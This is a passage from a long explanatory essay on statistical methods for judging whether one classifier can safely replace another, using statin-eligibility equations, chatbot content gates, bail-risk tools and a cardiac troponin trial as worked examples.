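| PCE 20%, PREVENT 10% | 1,284 (164) | 1,330 (169) | 588 (9.6%) |

At the lowest pair, the two equations select almost the same number of people and find almost the same number of events, but they classify one person in ten differently.

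The lowest pair also matters to someone who accepts the committee's break-even point of 3%. In the net benefit table, the PCE gate has a slightly higher net benefit at that threshold, but only because it treats more people. A doctor with a threshold of 3% should use the lower cut-offs, where PREVENT has the higher net benefit by about 0.4 per 1,000.

A cut-off can fit one version of a model better than another. With only PREVENT's basic inputs, 54.0% of the MESA participants would qualify for statins, compared with 50.4% when Murphy and colleagues added blood sugar, urine protein and neighborhood deprivation. The guideline uses the same 5% cut-off for both versions. Two clinics that follow the guideline may therefore treat the same patient differently because one has more test results.

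### Who gets different treatment

Even when a group's average risk is near the threshold, some people in it can be far from the threshold. Most of the 506 people who lost the advice had a PREVENT risk of 3% to 5%. Among all participants in that range, 8.4% of those with heavy calcium deposits in their heart arteries had an event, compared with 2.4% of those with none. Neither equation includes calcium. The guideline recommends a calcium scan for some patients when the decision is uncertain, and this could identify some of the people whom the switch would otherwise leave untreated.

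The changes also differ across racial and ethnic groups. In MESA, the share of Black participants advised to take a statin fell from 65.2% to 55.1%, while the shares of Hispanic and Chinese participants changed by a percentage point or less. At Vanderbilt, with the PREVENT cut-off lowered to 3%, 27.5% more patients were eligible than under the PCE at 7.5%, but eligibility rose by 32.7% among White patients and fell by 4.7% among Black patients.

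Whether Black patients are worse off depends on whether their new scores are accurate. If the PCE had overestimated their risk, some of those who lose the recommendation to take a statin didn't need the drug. In MESA, PREVENT was well calibrated for Black participants, who had 0.94 to 1.11 times as many events as it predicted. But everyone in MESA was at least 45, and Murphy and colleagues cite research in which PREVENT underestimated risk in young Black adults. Wright and colleagues add that eligible Black patients already take statins less often than White patients, so an underestimate would widen an existing gap.

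Two features of MESA may make PREVENT look better than it is. The data used to develop PREVENT included MESA participants, so MESA is not an independent test. Many participants also started taking statins during the study, which would have prevented some events, and *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* found that PREVENT underestimated risk in people who took none. Even a few missing events could change the result. If two more of the 506 people who lost the advice had had an event, the PCE gate would have been ahead at a threshold of 5%.

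### What else changed in the guideline

Doctors do not decide on statins by ten-year risk alone, and the 2026 guideline also changed several other rules. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) applied the full 2018 and 2026 guidelines to a national survey of 2,747 adults aged 30 to 79, weighted to represent 77.8 million people. The share eligible for statins rose from 39.8% to 54.3%. Of all adults, 16.5% became eligible and 2.1% lost eligibility.

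Based on ten-year scores alone, the share of adults at or above the cutoff fell in the national survey, as it did in MESA. In the survey, 32.7% were at or above 7.5% on the PCE, and 28.6% were at or above 5% on PREVENT. The increase came from other changes, mainly a new rule that makes a statin reasonable for adults aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is low but whose 30-year risk is at least 10%.

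Spitz and colleagues measured the effect of each change by reversing it while keeping the others. Removing the 30-year rule would shrink the newly eligible group by 66%, while going back to the PCE would shrink it by 11%. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) describes another analysis, weighted to represent 233 million adults, in which nearly 25 million more people became eligible. The largest increase was again among people with a low ten-year risk and a raised 30-year risk.

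With the main cut-offs of 7.5% and 5%, replacing the PCE with PREVENT slightly reduces the number of people whose ten-year risk qualifies them for a statin. Someone who compared only eligibility before and after the guideline would instead conclude that PREVENT leads doctors to recommend more statins.

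## How to test that two classifiers are equivalent

At a threshold of 5%, the 95% interval in MESA for the difference between the two statin gates ran from a lead of 1.7 per 1,000 people for the PCE to a lead of 2.3 per 1,000 for PREVENT. The interval includes zero, so a test would not have found a statistically significant difference. But a lead of 2.3 per 1,000 would be worth as much as sparing 44 in every 1,000 people a needless prescription, so the data don't rule out that one gate is clearly better.

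A significance test assumes there is no difference and rejects that assumption only if the data are hard to reconcile with it. Small studies rarely provide enough evidence to reject it, so a company that collects less data is more likely to see its two classifiers "pass". Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, says researchers often make the error of concluding from a non-significant result that an effect is absent. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, find the same error in audits where a medical AI model is called fair because its performance did not differ significantly between groups of patients.

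### Margins, equivalence and non-inferiority

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test starts from the assumption that the two classifiers differ by an amount that matters, and looks for evidence against it. The tester first sets an equivalence margin, which is the smallest difference that would matter. The two one-sided tests procedure then tests the assumption that the new classifier is worse by at least the margin and the assumption that it is better by at least the margin. If the tester can reject both at the 5% level, the classifiers count as equivalent.

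In practice, the tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks whether all of it lies inside the margin. This leaves 5% on each side, one side for each test. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still only 5%, because the true difference can't be beyond both ends of the margin at once.

For the two statin gates, the 90% interval runs from a lead of 1.4 per 1,000 for the PCE to a lead of 2.0 per 1,000 for PREVENT. The gates are therefore equivalent if the margin is 3 per 1,000, but if it is 1 per 1,000, the study is too small to determine whether they are equivalent.

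A non-inferiority test checks only whether the new gate is worse by the margin or more. This suits most replacements, since a company that switches to a cheaper classifier won't mind if it is also better. With a margin of 1.5 per 1,000, PREVENT passes a non-inferiority test against the PCE but fails an equivalence test, because it might be better by more than 1.5. The equivalence test, which is two-sided, is right when a difference in either direction is a problem. Watson and colleagues use it because a model that works much better for one group of patients than for another is unfair whichever group benefits.

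Statistics can't determine the margin. *baymedr*, a guide to software for these tests, leaves the choice to experts in the field or to regulators. Watson and colleagues borrow their margin from a guideline on discrimination in American hiring, which treats a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's as a possible reason to investigate. They warn that a real audit should base its margin on ethical and clinical judgment about each case.

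The margin has to be small compared with the current gate's net benefit, and one that sounds strict can still be far too large. In the chatbot example, Gate A had a net benefit of 68.9 per 10,000 requests at a threshold of 5%. A tester who allowed a loss of one percentage point, or 100 per 10,000, would accept a replacement that blocks nothing, because its net benefit of zero is a loss of only 68.9.

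Losses within the margin can also add up. If each of ten successive replacements is worse than its predecessor by just under the margin, all ten can pass and the last can be nearly ten margins worse than the original. Drug regulators call this bio-creep. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) divides one allowance for error among all future tests, which keeps the chance of even one false verdict below a set level. This makes it unlikely that a replacement will pass by luck, but it doesn't stop a series of real losses that each fall within the margin. To catch those, the tester also has to compare each replacement with the original.

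### Labelling only the cases where the gates disagree

The most efficient way to compare two classifiers is to run both on the same cases. Only the cases where they lead to different actions need to be labeled as harmful or harmless, because the other cases can't reveal a difference between them.

On a discordant case, exactly one gate is wrong. Score the case +1 if the new gate is wrong and −1 if the old one is, and score every other case 0. The average score is the difference in error rates. The square of the score is 1 on every discordant case and 0 elsewhere, so the average square is the disagreement rate d. The variance is this average minus the square of the difference itself, which is negligible when the gates are about equally accurate. For n cases, therefore,

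standard error ≈ √(d/n)

If two gates are each wrong on 5% of cases and disagree on 1%, the variance per case is 0.01. If the tester ran the gates on separate samples, the variance would be 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.095, so each gate would need about 9.5 times as many cases for the same precision.

The sample size follows from the standard error. To pass a one-sided 5% test, the estimated difference has to lie at least 1.645 standard errors inside the margin m. For a 90% chance of passing when the gates are in fact equally good, the margin has to be wider by another 1.282 standard errors. This gives

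n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × d/m² ≈ 8.56 × d/m²

If two classifiers disagree on 1% of cases and the margin is 0.1 percentage points, the required sample size n is 8.56 × 0.01/0.001², or about 86,000 cases. Only the 860 or so cases on which the classifiers disagree need labels.

| Disagreement rate | Margin (percentage points) | Cases to run through both gates | Cases to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1 | 43,000 | 210 |
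| 1% | 0.1 | 86,000 | 860 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 171,000 | 3,400 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 856,000 | 86,000 |
| 10% | 1 | 8,600 | 860 |

The test needs 8.56 × (d/m)² labels, so doubling the disagreement rate d quadruples the number of labels, though it only doubles the number of cases. A two-sided equivalence test with the same power needs about 108,000 cases instead of 86,000. If the new gate is really worse by half the margin, a non-inferiority test needs four times as many cases.

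Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues built this idea into a system that tests each new version of a model automatically (*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, 2019). For two versions that disagree on 10% of cases, their method needs 2,188 labels to estimate the difference in accuracy to within one point. That is more than the 860 in the table because they wanted 99.99% reliability and used a bound that holds for any sample size. At five seconds a label, labeling takes about three hours.

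If the disagreement rate is below the margin, the difference in error rates must be too, and no labels are needed. Balachandran's method checks this first on unlabelled cases and collects labels only if the check fails. He replayed 1,672 tests of updates whose true loss of accuracy was within a tolerance of one point, and 56% passed without any labels. Where the models disagreed on more than 1% of cases, the method needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling cases at random. It also caught 651 of 660 updates that reduced accuracy by two points or more.

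The 56% is probably too optimistic for a change of model. Most of Balachandran's harmless updates were small, such as storing the same weights at lower precision, and typically changed fewer than one decision in a thousand. When he fine-tuned small language models instead, the old and new versions disagreed on up to 31% of cases.

Two habits can invalidate such a test. One is checking the results every day and stopping as soon as the new gate passes, because each check is another chance to pass by luck. Balachandran uses intervals that remain valid however often the tester checks, but they require more data. The other habit is choosing cases to label because something went wrong, such as a user complaining. The labelled disagreements are then worse than the rest, which biases the estimate. The tester can still use a second model to pick out suspicious cases, as long as every disagreement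 has a known chance of selection that doesn't depend on its outcome.

### When harm is rare

The 86,000-case test could be useless for a gate against a rare harm. If 0.05% of cases are harmful, the sample contains about 43 of them. A gate that missed all 43 would lose only 0.05 percentage points of accuracy, half the margin. Sensitivity therefore needs its own margin, and the sample needs enough harmful cases to test it.

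A perfect score on a small sample is weak evidence. If a gate misses a share p of harmful cases, its chance of catching all n harmful cases in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A gate that catches all 300 harmful examples in a test could still have a miss rate of about 1%, because a gate with that miss rate has a 4.9% chance of catching all 300.

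To include 300 harmful cases, a random sample needs about 30,000 cases if 1% are harmful, or 30 million if ten in a million are. Watson and colleagues calculated how many patients are needed to test whether a model's sensitivity is similar in two groups. For an 80% chance of passing when the sensitivities are equal, the test needs about 600 patients if half have the disease and 30,700 if 1% do.

The sample-size formula also works within the harmful cases alone. If two gates disagree on 5% of harmful cases and the margin is two percentage points of sensitivity, the test needs about 1,070 harmful cases. Labelling ordinary disagreements won't show how many harmful cases both gates miss, which is needed to judge whether either gate is good enough, though not to decide which is better.

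The same scarcity limits comparisons of net benefit. Of the 721 people about whom the statin gates disagreed, only 37 had an event. At a threshold of 5%, a needless prescription counts 1/19 as much as a missed event, and the variance depends on the square of that weight. The 37 people therefore account for 95% of the variance in the comparison.

Testers can find more harmful cases by sampling more heavily where harm is likely, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 10,000 requests and the staff have time to label 950. At least one classifier gives a very high score to 1,000 of the 10,000. The staff label 500 of these and find 50 harmful requests. They label 450 of the other 9,000 and find nine.

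Each labelled request in the high-score group stands for two requests, and each in the low-score group stands for 20. The estimate is therefore 50 × 2 + 9 × 20, or 280 harmful requests, which is 2.8% of the disagreements. Without the weights, it would be 59 out of 950, or 6.2%. The estimate is sensitive to errors in the low-score group, where one more harmful label would add 20 to the total.

A test set built from collected examples of harm needs weighting too. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* argues this for medical studies that include extra patients with the disease. In the chatbot example, Gate A stops 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 4% of harmless ones, while Gate B stops 70% and wrongly blocks 1%. On a test set that is half harmful, at a threshold of 10%, Gate A has a net benefit of 0.448 and Gate B has 0.349. At the same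 threshold but with the real base rate of 1%, Gate B has the higher net benefit, 0.0059 compared with 0.0046.

### Choosing cut-offs on separate data

These tests treat each gate's cut-off as fixed. If the tester picks the cut-off that looks best on the test data, some of its apparent success is luck that won't recur. A comparison is unfair if the tester tunes only the new classifier's cut-off on the test data.

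*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) measured how much the choice of data matters. In the paper, a gate accepts a model's answer if the model's confidence reaches the cut-off, and otherwise sends the decision to a person or a stronger model. Coverage is the share of decisions a gate accepts, and realised risk is the share of accepted decisions that are wrong. The aim was to maximise coverage with a risk of at most 5%.

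One task was to identify which of 150 purposes a request to a virtual assistant had. The other was to make office decisions, such as whether to pay an invoice, which were scored against another model's answers. Rafe and Das chose cut-offs in three ways: on the scored decisions ("in-sample"), on separate data ("held-out"), and with a method that guarantees a limit on the risk. The realised risk and its 95% upper bound in the table are for the held-out cut-off.

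| Model and task | In-sample coverage | Held-out coverage | Realised risk | Upper bound | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, requests | 93% | 93% | 4.9% | 6.6% | 53% |
| Jev, office decisions | 13% | 17% | 5.8% | 8.4% | 8% |
| Kev-9B, office decisions | 12% | 2% | 0% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, office decisions | 42% | 41% | 4.9% | 6.4% | 16% |
| Gemma-4-31B, office decisions | 28% | 38% | 7.2% | 8.9% | 0% |

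The rows for Qwen and Gemma use the probabilities the models assign to each option, not the confidence they state in words. For Jev's request gate, it made little difference whether the cut-off was chosen in-sample or on separate data. Kev-9B lost most of its coverage when the cut-off came from separate data. Gemma's held-out cut-off accepted more decisions than its in-sample one but exceeded the risk target.

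The rule of three also applies to Kev-9B's realised risk of zero. With no errors, its upper bound of 6.6% corresponds to only 44 accepted decisions. Four other gates in the benchmark also made no errors on office decisions, but they accepted only one to 21 decisions each, so their upper bounds ranged from 95% down to 13.3%.

Testing a cut-off on held-out data gives an unbiased estimate of its risk but doesn't guarantee that the risk stays within a limit. To get a guarantee, Rafe and Das listed 50 possible cut-offs in advance and tested on separate data whether each kept the risk at or below 5%, correcting for the 50 tests. They used the lowest cut-off that passed. With 90% confidence, its risk on similar new decisions is at most 5%. For Jev's request gate, using this cut-off reduced coverage from 93% to 53%, and the realised risk fell to 0.9%. An organization that needs the guarantee would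 therefore have to review almost half the requests instead of 7%.

Repeated use makes a test set less reliable in a similar way, because developers learn from each result. Renggli and colleagues calculated how many labels it takes to estimate a model's accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability. Testing one model takes about 46,000 labels. Testing 32 successive models on the same set takes 63,000 if the developers never see the results and 157,000 if they learn after each test whether the model passed.

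### A measure that statisticians distrust

Medical researchers often compare an old and a new model with the net reclassification improvement, which is the sum of two differences. The first is the share of people who had the event whom the new model moved to a higher risk category, minus the share it moved to a lower one. The second is the share of people who didn't have the event whom it moved lower, minus the share it moved higher.

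For the two statin gates in MESA, with one cut-off each, the result is −3.55% among people who had an event and +4.85% among the others. The total of +1.3% seems to favor PREVENT, but adding the two percentages weights the errors in a way nobody chose. There were 5,732 people without an event and 366 with one, so the sum treats about 16 needless prescriptions as equal to one missed event. That ratio corresponds to a threshold of 6%, which is the base rate. For a chatbot with a base rate of 1%, the same formula would treat 99 wrongful blocks as equal to one missed harmful request, even if the company would weight them differently.

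Statisticians also distrust the measure because it tends to be positive even when the new model only adds a useless predictor. *Reclassification calibration test for censored survival data* (Demler, Paynter and Cook, 2018) uses the records of 27,464 women, grouped into three categories of heart risk. Adding smoking to a model moved 1,531 women to another category, and adding a predictor with no information moved 292. Calculated from the paper's tables, the net reclassification improvement is about 2.9% for smoking and 0.8% for the useless predictor.

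Demler and colleagues propose checking whether the people whose classification changed had as many events as each model predicted. In MESA, 506 people lost the statin recommendation. Each had a risk of at least 7.5% according to the PCE, so about 38 or more of them should have had an event. Only 25 did, which fits PREVENT's estimates of less than 5%.

### Whether net benefit needs a test at all

Some statisticians reject significance tests for net benefit. In their 2023 paper, Vickers and colleagues imagine a traveller who has to catch a train and can take either of two buses. Based on past data, the estimated chance of arriving on time is 70% with the first bus and 67% with the second, and the difference is far from significant. The traveller should still take the first bus, because they have to choose one and nothing favors the second.

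They apply the same reasoning to a model for deciding on prostate biopsies, tested on 600 hypothetical men. At a threshold of 10%, compared with doing a biopsy on everyone, using the model is equivalent to avoiding nine biopsies per 100 men, but the difference narrowly misses statistical significance. At a threshold of 7.5%, a study would need about 12,000 men to show a significant benefit. At 5%, even 250,000 would probably be too few. Doctors who waited for a significant result would keep doing unnecessary biopsies for years.

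Vickers and colleagues were more favorable to intervals in 2008, when they recommended reporting a 95% interval for the difference in net benefit at a few key thresholds. The statisticians Kerr, Marsh and Janes still defend intervals, arguing that policy makers need some measure of uncertainty, especially when the current policy is to treat no one. The 2023 paper accepts that uncertainty matters, but uses it to decide whether more research is worthwhile. One measure it suggests is the probability that a model is the best option.

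For PREVENT against the PCE in MESA, a rough calculation from the crude counts puts this probability at about 60% at a threshold of 5% and 93% at 7.5%. A doctor who has to choose between them now should use PREVENT at either threshold. The difference between them isn't significant in either case, but the case for more research is much stronger at 5%.

The argument is less convincing for a company that already has a working gate. Unlike the traveller, the company can wait for more data, running the new gate alongside the old one without acting on the new gate's decisions. Waiting has drawbacks, such as the higher cost of running the old classifier, which the company can weigh against the harm that waiting might prevent.

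When harm is rare, a small test also gives a poor estimate of how often a gate will miss it. A new gate that catches all 20 harmful examples has a measured miss rate of zero, but if every miss rate seemed equally likely before the test, its expected miss rate afterwards is 1/22, or 4.5%. An old gate that misses three of 100 harmful examples has a higher measured miss rate, 3%, but its expected miss rate, calculated in the same way, is lower than the new gate's, at 3.9%.

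The harm a wrong choice could do matters too. A hospital that adopts a slightly worse statin gate can switch back after a year and will have lost little, but switching back doesn't undo the harm if a new gate lets through a request that leads to a catastrophe. In principle, giving missed cases a large enough weight accounts for this, but people may disagree about that weight by a factor of a thousand. A non-inferiority margin for sensitivity lets them require evidence about misses before switching without first agreeing on the weight.

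## What downstream outcomes can and cannot validate

The tests described so far compare decisions. A comparison of outcomes measures what happens afterwards, such as how many people have a heart attack or commit a crime under each gate. Several steps lie between a classifier and those results:

score → action → effect → outcome

A difference between two classifiers can vanish at any of these steps. Suppose a hospital replaces its heart-risk classifier, and almost all of its 1,000 patients get a different score. Most of them stay on the same side of the cut-off, so the recommendation changes for only 100, from no drug to a drug. Doctors follow the new recommendation for 50 of these patients and ignore it for the rest. The drug prevents one heart attack for every 50 people who take it, so the new classifier prevents one heart attack per 1,000 patients:

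0.10 × 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.001

If the hospital counts only deaths, and that heart attack would not have been fatal, the results show no difference at all.

The product is zero whenever one of its three factors is, so gates that prescribe a useless drug are all outcome-equivalent.

*Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision-Making* summarizes two randomized trials of the GRACE score, which estimates risk in patients with a suspected heart attack. In UKGRIS, with 3,050 patients, using the score improved neither treatment nor outcomes at 12 months. In AGRIS, with 2,318 patients, doctors who used the score did more invasive procedures, but outcomes at 12 months were the same.

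*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a Wisconsin system that predicts which pupils will drop out. An observational study suggested that the system had little or no effect on pupils' success. But at Georgia State University, advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points in a six-year randomized trial. This result doesn't show that Georgia State's predictions were better, because the trial tested the predictions and the advising together.

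### When the intervention changes the outcome

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 10% risk of a heart attack without treatment, and half of them start a drug that lowers the risk to 7%. They will have about 50 + 35 = 85 heart attacks. A classifier that gave everyone a risk of 8.5% looks well calibrated against these outcomes, and one that gave everyone 10% seems to overestimate. But a doctor deciding whether to start the drug needs to know the untreated risk, which is 10%. If doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is above 9%, they will treat these patients only if they use the classifier that predicted 10%.

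Humpherys and Jones place this kind of condition on their hypothetical tool for chest discomfort. The tool's table of 30-day risks describes patients under usual care, so the risks apply only as long as the tool doesn't change that care.

The problem affects the comparison of the two American heart-risk equations. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* followed 193,885 patients of a Californian health system for ten years from 2013. None had taken a statin in the previous two years, but 48.8% filled at least one statin prescription during the study. For each equation, the table shows the patients whose estimated risk was between 7.5% and 10%.

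| | PREVENT: predicted | PREVENT: observed | PCE: predicted | PCE: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 8.6% | 8.1% | 8.7% | 4.5% |
| No statin during the study | 8.6% | 13.5% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Statin during the study | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 3.0% |

Among all patients, PREVENT's predictions were nearly right, while the PCE predicted almost twice the observed risk. Among those who never took a statin, the PCE was nearly right and PREVENT's predictions were far too low. The researchers conclude that doctors who rely on PREVENT alone may undertreat patients.

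The split between the two groups probably exaggerates the problem. Nobody assigned the statins at random, so the groups may differ in other ways. The study also counted patients as statin users only if they filled a prescription before any heart attack or stroke. Someone who had a heart attack in the first year had little time to fill one beforehand, so early heart attacks are more likely to be counted in the no-statin group. The observed risks fit this explanation. In the PREVENT columns, statin users had less than half the risk of non-users, even though the 2026 guideline assumes that a moderate dose lowers risk by only 35%, and few users took the drug consistently.

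A rough calculation avoids the split. About 73% of the patients in the PREVENT columns filled a prescription. If all of them had taken a statin throughout and it had lowered their risk by 35%, the group's untreated risk would have been 8.1/(1 − 0.73 × 0.35), or 10.9%. The same calculation for the PCE gives 6.0%. Since most users took statins only some of the time, the untreated risks were probably between 8.1% and 10.9% for the PREVENT group and between 4.5% and 6.0% for the PCE group. On these assumptions, PREVENT's 8.6% may be somewhat low, but the PCE's 8.7% is clearly too high.

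### When the intervention hides the outcome

A bank lends to 800 of 1,000 applicants, and 40 of the 800 default. A new classifier would refuse 100 of those 800, including 25 who defaulted, and would accept 60 of the 200 whom the bank refused. Of the 760 people it would lend to, 15 are known to have defaulted. Nobody knows whether the 60 would have defaulted, because they never got a loan. The new default rate could be anything from 2.0% to 9.9%, compared with the bank's 5%, so these outcomes don't show whether the new classifier would be better.

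The selective labels problem arises when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are observed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea in machine learning to a 2017 paper, and in medicine to research from 1983 on "verification bias", which arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease.

If the new classifier only refused more people than the old one, the bank could count its mistakes from existing records, because it already lent to the people the new classifier would refuse and knows whether they repaid. The bank can't test a more lenient classifier this way, because it has no repayment records for the people the old one refused.

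The gap can also persist from one model to the next. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies lenders and others who use outcomes to evaluate a new model when the previous model determined which outcomes they could see. If the first model wrongly rejects almost all self-employed applicants, the bank collects almost no data that could correct the mistake.

One remedy is to estimate the missing outcomes from similar cases. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) fits a model to the people whose outcomes are known and uses its predictions for the others. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) names two conditions for evaluating algorithms from such records. In the bank's case they are:

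- Among applicants with the same recorded facts, those refused would have repaid as often as those accepted.
- Applicants of every recorded kind had some chance of being accepted.

A human decision-maker tends to break the first condition. A loan officer may refuse someone for giving evasive answers, and a judge may react to something said in court that isn't in the file. An automatic gate that logs all its inputs satisfies the first condition but breaks the second, because it refuses everyone on the wrong side of its cut-off. A bank could fix this by lending to a random one in 20 of the people it would otherwise refuse and counting each of them 20 times. It can afford to do this with small loans, but the method is too risky where letting a case through could be disastrous.

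When unrecorded facts may have mattered, an analyst can still calculate a range. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops methods for this, which require the analyst to state a limit on how much those facts could matter. Suppose accepted applicants whose records resemble the bank's 60 unknown cases default 10% of the time. If the refused applicants would default between one and two times as often, the new classifier's default rate is between 2.8% and 3.6%, which is better than 5%. The conclusion reverses only if they would default nearly four times as often. People who disagree about the missing outcomes can then debate whether a factor of four is plausible.

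### When people override the classifier

Many classifiers only advise the people who make decisions. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which caseworkers mostly ignored a tool that suggested employment programs. People may also start ignoring a tool because it raises too many alarms. In one evaluation, a widely used sepsis model issued alerts for 18% of all hospital patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

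*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, that measured how much a recommendation changes decisions. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers chose at random whether the judge saw it. The counts below cover 1,891 first arrests and come from the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

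| | Judge didn't see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA agreed | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| PSA recommended bail, judge released | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| PSA recommended release, judge required bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

Seeing the recommendation reduced the judge's disagreement with it from 30.1% to 24.5%, so it changed the judge's decision in roughly one in five of the cases where they would have disagreed. If a replacement for the PSA reversed 10% of its recommendations and the judge responded in the same way, only about 2% of decisions would change.

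To find out whether the judge's decisions got better, the researchers had to deal with selective labels. A false positive here is a person who had to post bail but would have committed no crime if released on a signature. Nobody can count these people directly, but because of the randomization, both groups should contain the same share of people who would commit no crime if released. Suppose that share is H per 1,000, and the judge releases 560 of these H people without the PSA and 565 with it. The number who face needless bail then falls from H − 560 to H − 565, so the PSA has prevented five needless bail decisions per 1,000, whatever H is.

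This method assumes that the PSA affects arrested people only through the judge's decision, and that seeing it in one case doesn't affect the judge's next decision. Under these assumptions, the method separates the two kinds of mistake, which a simple comparison of crime rates can't do. For example, a bad tool might reduce crime by persuading the judge to require bail from everyone.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in how often the judge made wrong decisions of either kind. They describe the analysis as an illustration, because it used interim data from about 40% of the cases in the experiment. They also didn't test for equivalence within a margin, so a modest improvement or harm is still possible.

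The researchers could say more about what would happen if the PSA replaced the judge. In the 195 cases where only the PSA recommended bail, the judge released the person, so the court could see what happened next. In the 89 cases where only the judge imposed bail, the court couldn't see what would have happened without it. The researchers therefore calculated a range of possible results, which was narrow enough to show that the PSA alone would lead to more needless bail. For new crimes, the judge alone was preferable if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime. At lower ratios, the comparison was inconclusive. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts as the PSA.

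These results concern decisions more than outcomes. The method counts a decision to require bail as correct if the person would have committed a crime if released on a signature, even if bail did not prevent it. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that separating preventable crimes from the rest requires stronger assumptions.

### Comparing two gates in use

The most direct way to compare outcomes is to assign each case to one of two gates at random, but the cases on which the gates agree dilute any difference between them. Suppose two gates disagree on 5% of cases, and on those cases the better gate lowers the rate of bad outcomes from 11% to 9%. Over all cases, the difference is only 0.1 percentage points. If the overall rate of bad outcomes is about 10%, a trial would need about 2.8 million cases for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

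*Learning to Match* (2018) describes this problem for models on a commercial website. As the models improve, they disagree less, until a randomized comparison can hardly detect the effect of a new model.

A better design runs both gates on every case. The system follows their recommendation when they agree and picks one of the two at random to follow when they disagree. In the example, the trial would need about 7,000 cases where the gates disagree. Finding them would take 141,000 cases overall, but only the 7,000 would need follow-up. The design works only if nobody reacts to the scores themselves and if it is acceptable to decide the disputed cases at random.

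An organization can also run the new gate silently, recording what it would have done while the old gate makes the decisions. This measures how often the two gates disagree, without risk to anyone. It also shows what happens in those cases under the old gate, but not what would have happened under the new one.

A Scottish trial of a blood test shows how much that missing half can matter. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and doctors use it to diagnose heart attacks. Shah, Anand and colleagues (2018), in *High-sensitivity troponin in the evaluation of patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome*, studied the switch to a more precise test with lower cut-offs in ten hospitals. The laboratories ran both tests on every patient's blood. For the first 6 to 12 months doctors saw only the old result, and afterwards only the new one. The researchers randomly assigned hospitals,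 rather than patients, to switch early or late because reporting two tests with different cut-offs in the same hospital could have led to mistakes.

Of 48,282 patients, 1,771 (3.7%) were positive only on the new test. Of the 720 such patients in the silent phase, 15% had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year, so the old test was missing people in real danger. After the switch, there was no sign of improvement once the researchers adjusted for differences between the phases, although the silent-phase result alone would have been a strong argument for the new test. The unadjusted figure after the switch was 12% of 1,051 patients, and the adjusted odds ratio was 1.10 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.61).

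The new test did change care. Lee, Doudesis and colleagues (2023) report in *Implementation of a high sensitivity cardiac troponin I assay* that these patients stayed in hospital for a median of 51 hours instead of 21 and were more likely to get statins and other drugs. But these changes did not lead to different outcomes, at least in the first year. One reason may be that only a third of the patients had the classic kind of heart attack that those treatments are meant for.

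The results looked different after five years, when Lee and colleagues counted heart attacks and deaths from any cause. Among patients who were positive only on the new test, the adjusted risk was 18% lower after the switch. The table gives the unadjusted figures for all three groups.

| Heart attack or death within five years | Old test in use | New test in use |
|---|---|---|
| Positive only on the new test | 63% | 54% |
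| Positive on the old test | 57% | 51% |
| Negative on both | 21% | 19% |

The second and third rows are a useful check because the switch shouldn't have changed these patients' diagnoses, yet their results also improved. This is partly because patients in the later phase were somewhat younger and healthier. After adjustment, the risk for all patients together fell by only 3%. But when Lee and colleagues looked only at the months in which some hospitals had switched and others had not, the risk fell by 24% for the discordant patients and by 13% for all patients.

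The discordant patients can't account for that 13%. They had about 8% of all the heart attacks and deaths in the study, so a fall of 24% among them would lower the total by about 2%. Something else must have differed between the hospitals or the phases. For example, doctors may have used the exact low readings, which the old test didn't report. The long-term benefit for the discordant patients may be real, but the trial is weaker evidence for it than the 18% suggests.

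### How much weight outcomes deserve

A gate is meant to improve outcomes, and comparing them can show when greater accuracy does no good. This happens outside medicine too. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) reviews studies that tested recommendation algorithms both on past data and with real users. In most of these studies, the algorithm that was most accurate on past data was not the most successful with users. *Learning to Match* adds that some website features need only a good-enough model, so a real gain in accuracy brings no visible benefit.

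But outcome comparisons are slow. The Scottish trial took five years to reach a result that contradicted its first one, and the statin study took ten. A classifier replaced every few months will be gone before such a study ends. Before-and-after comparisons are faster but easy to misread, because other things change at the same time. Liu and colleagues cite a 67% fall in pretrial detention after New Jersey introduced a risk assessment in 2017, but warn that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of wider reforms.

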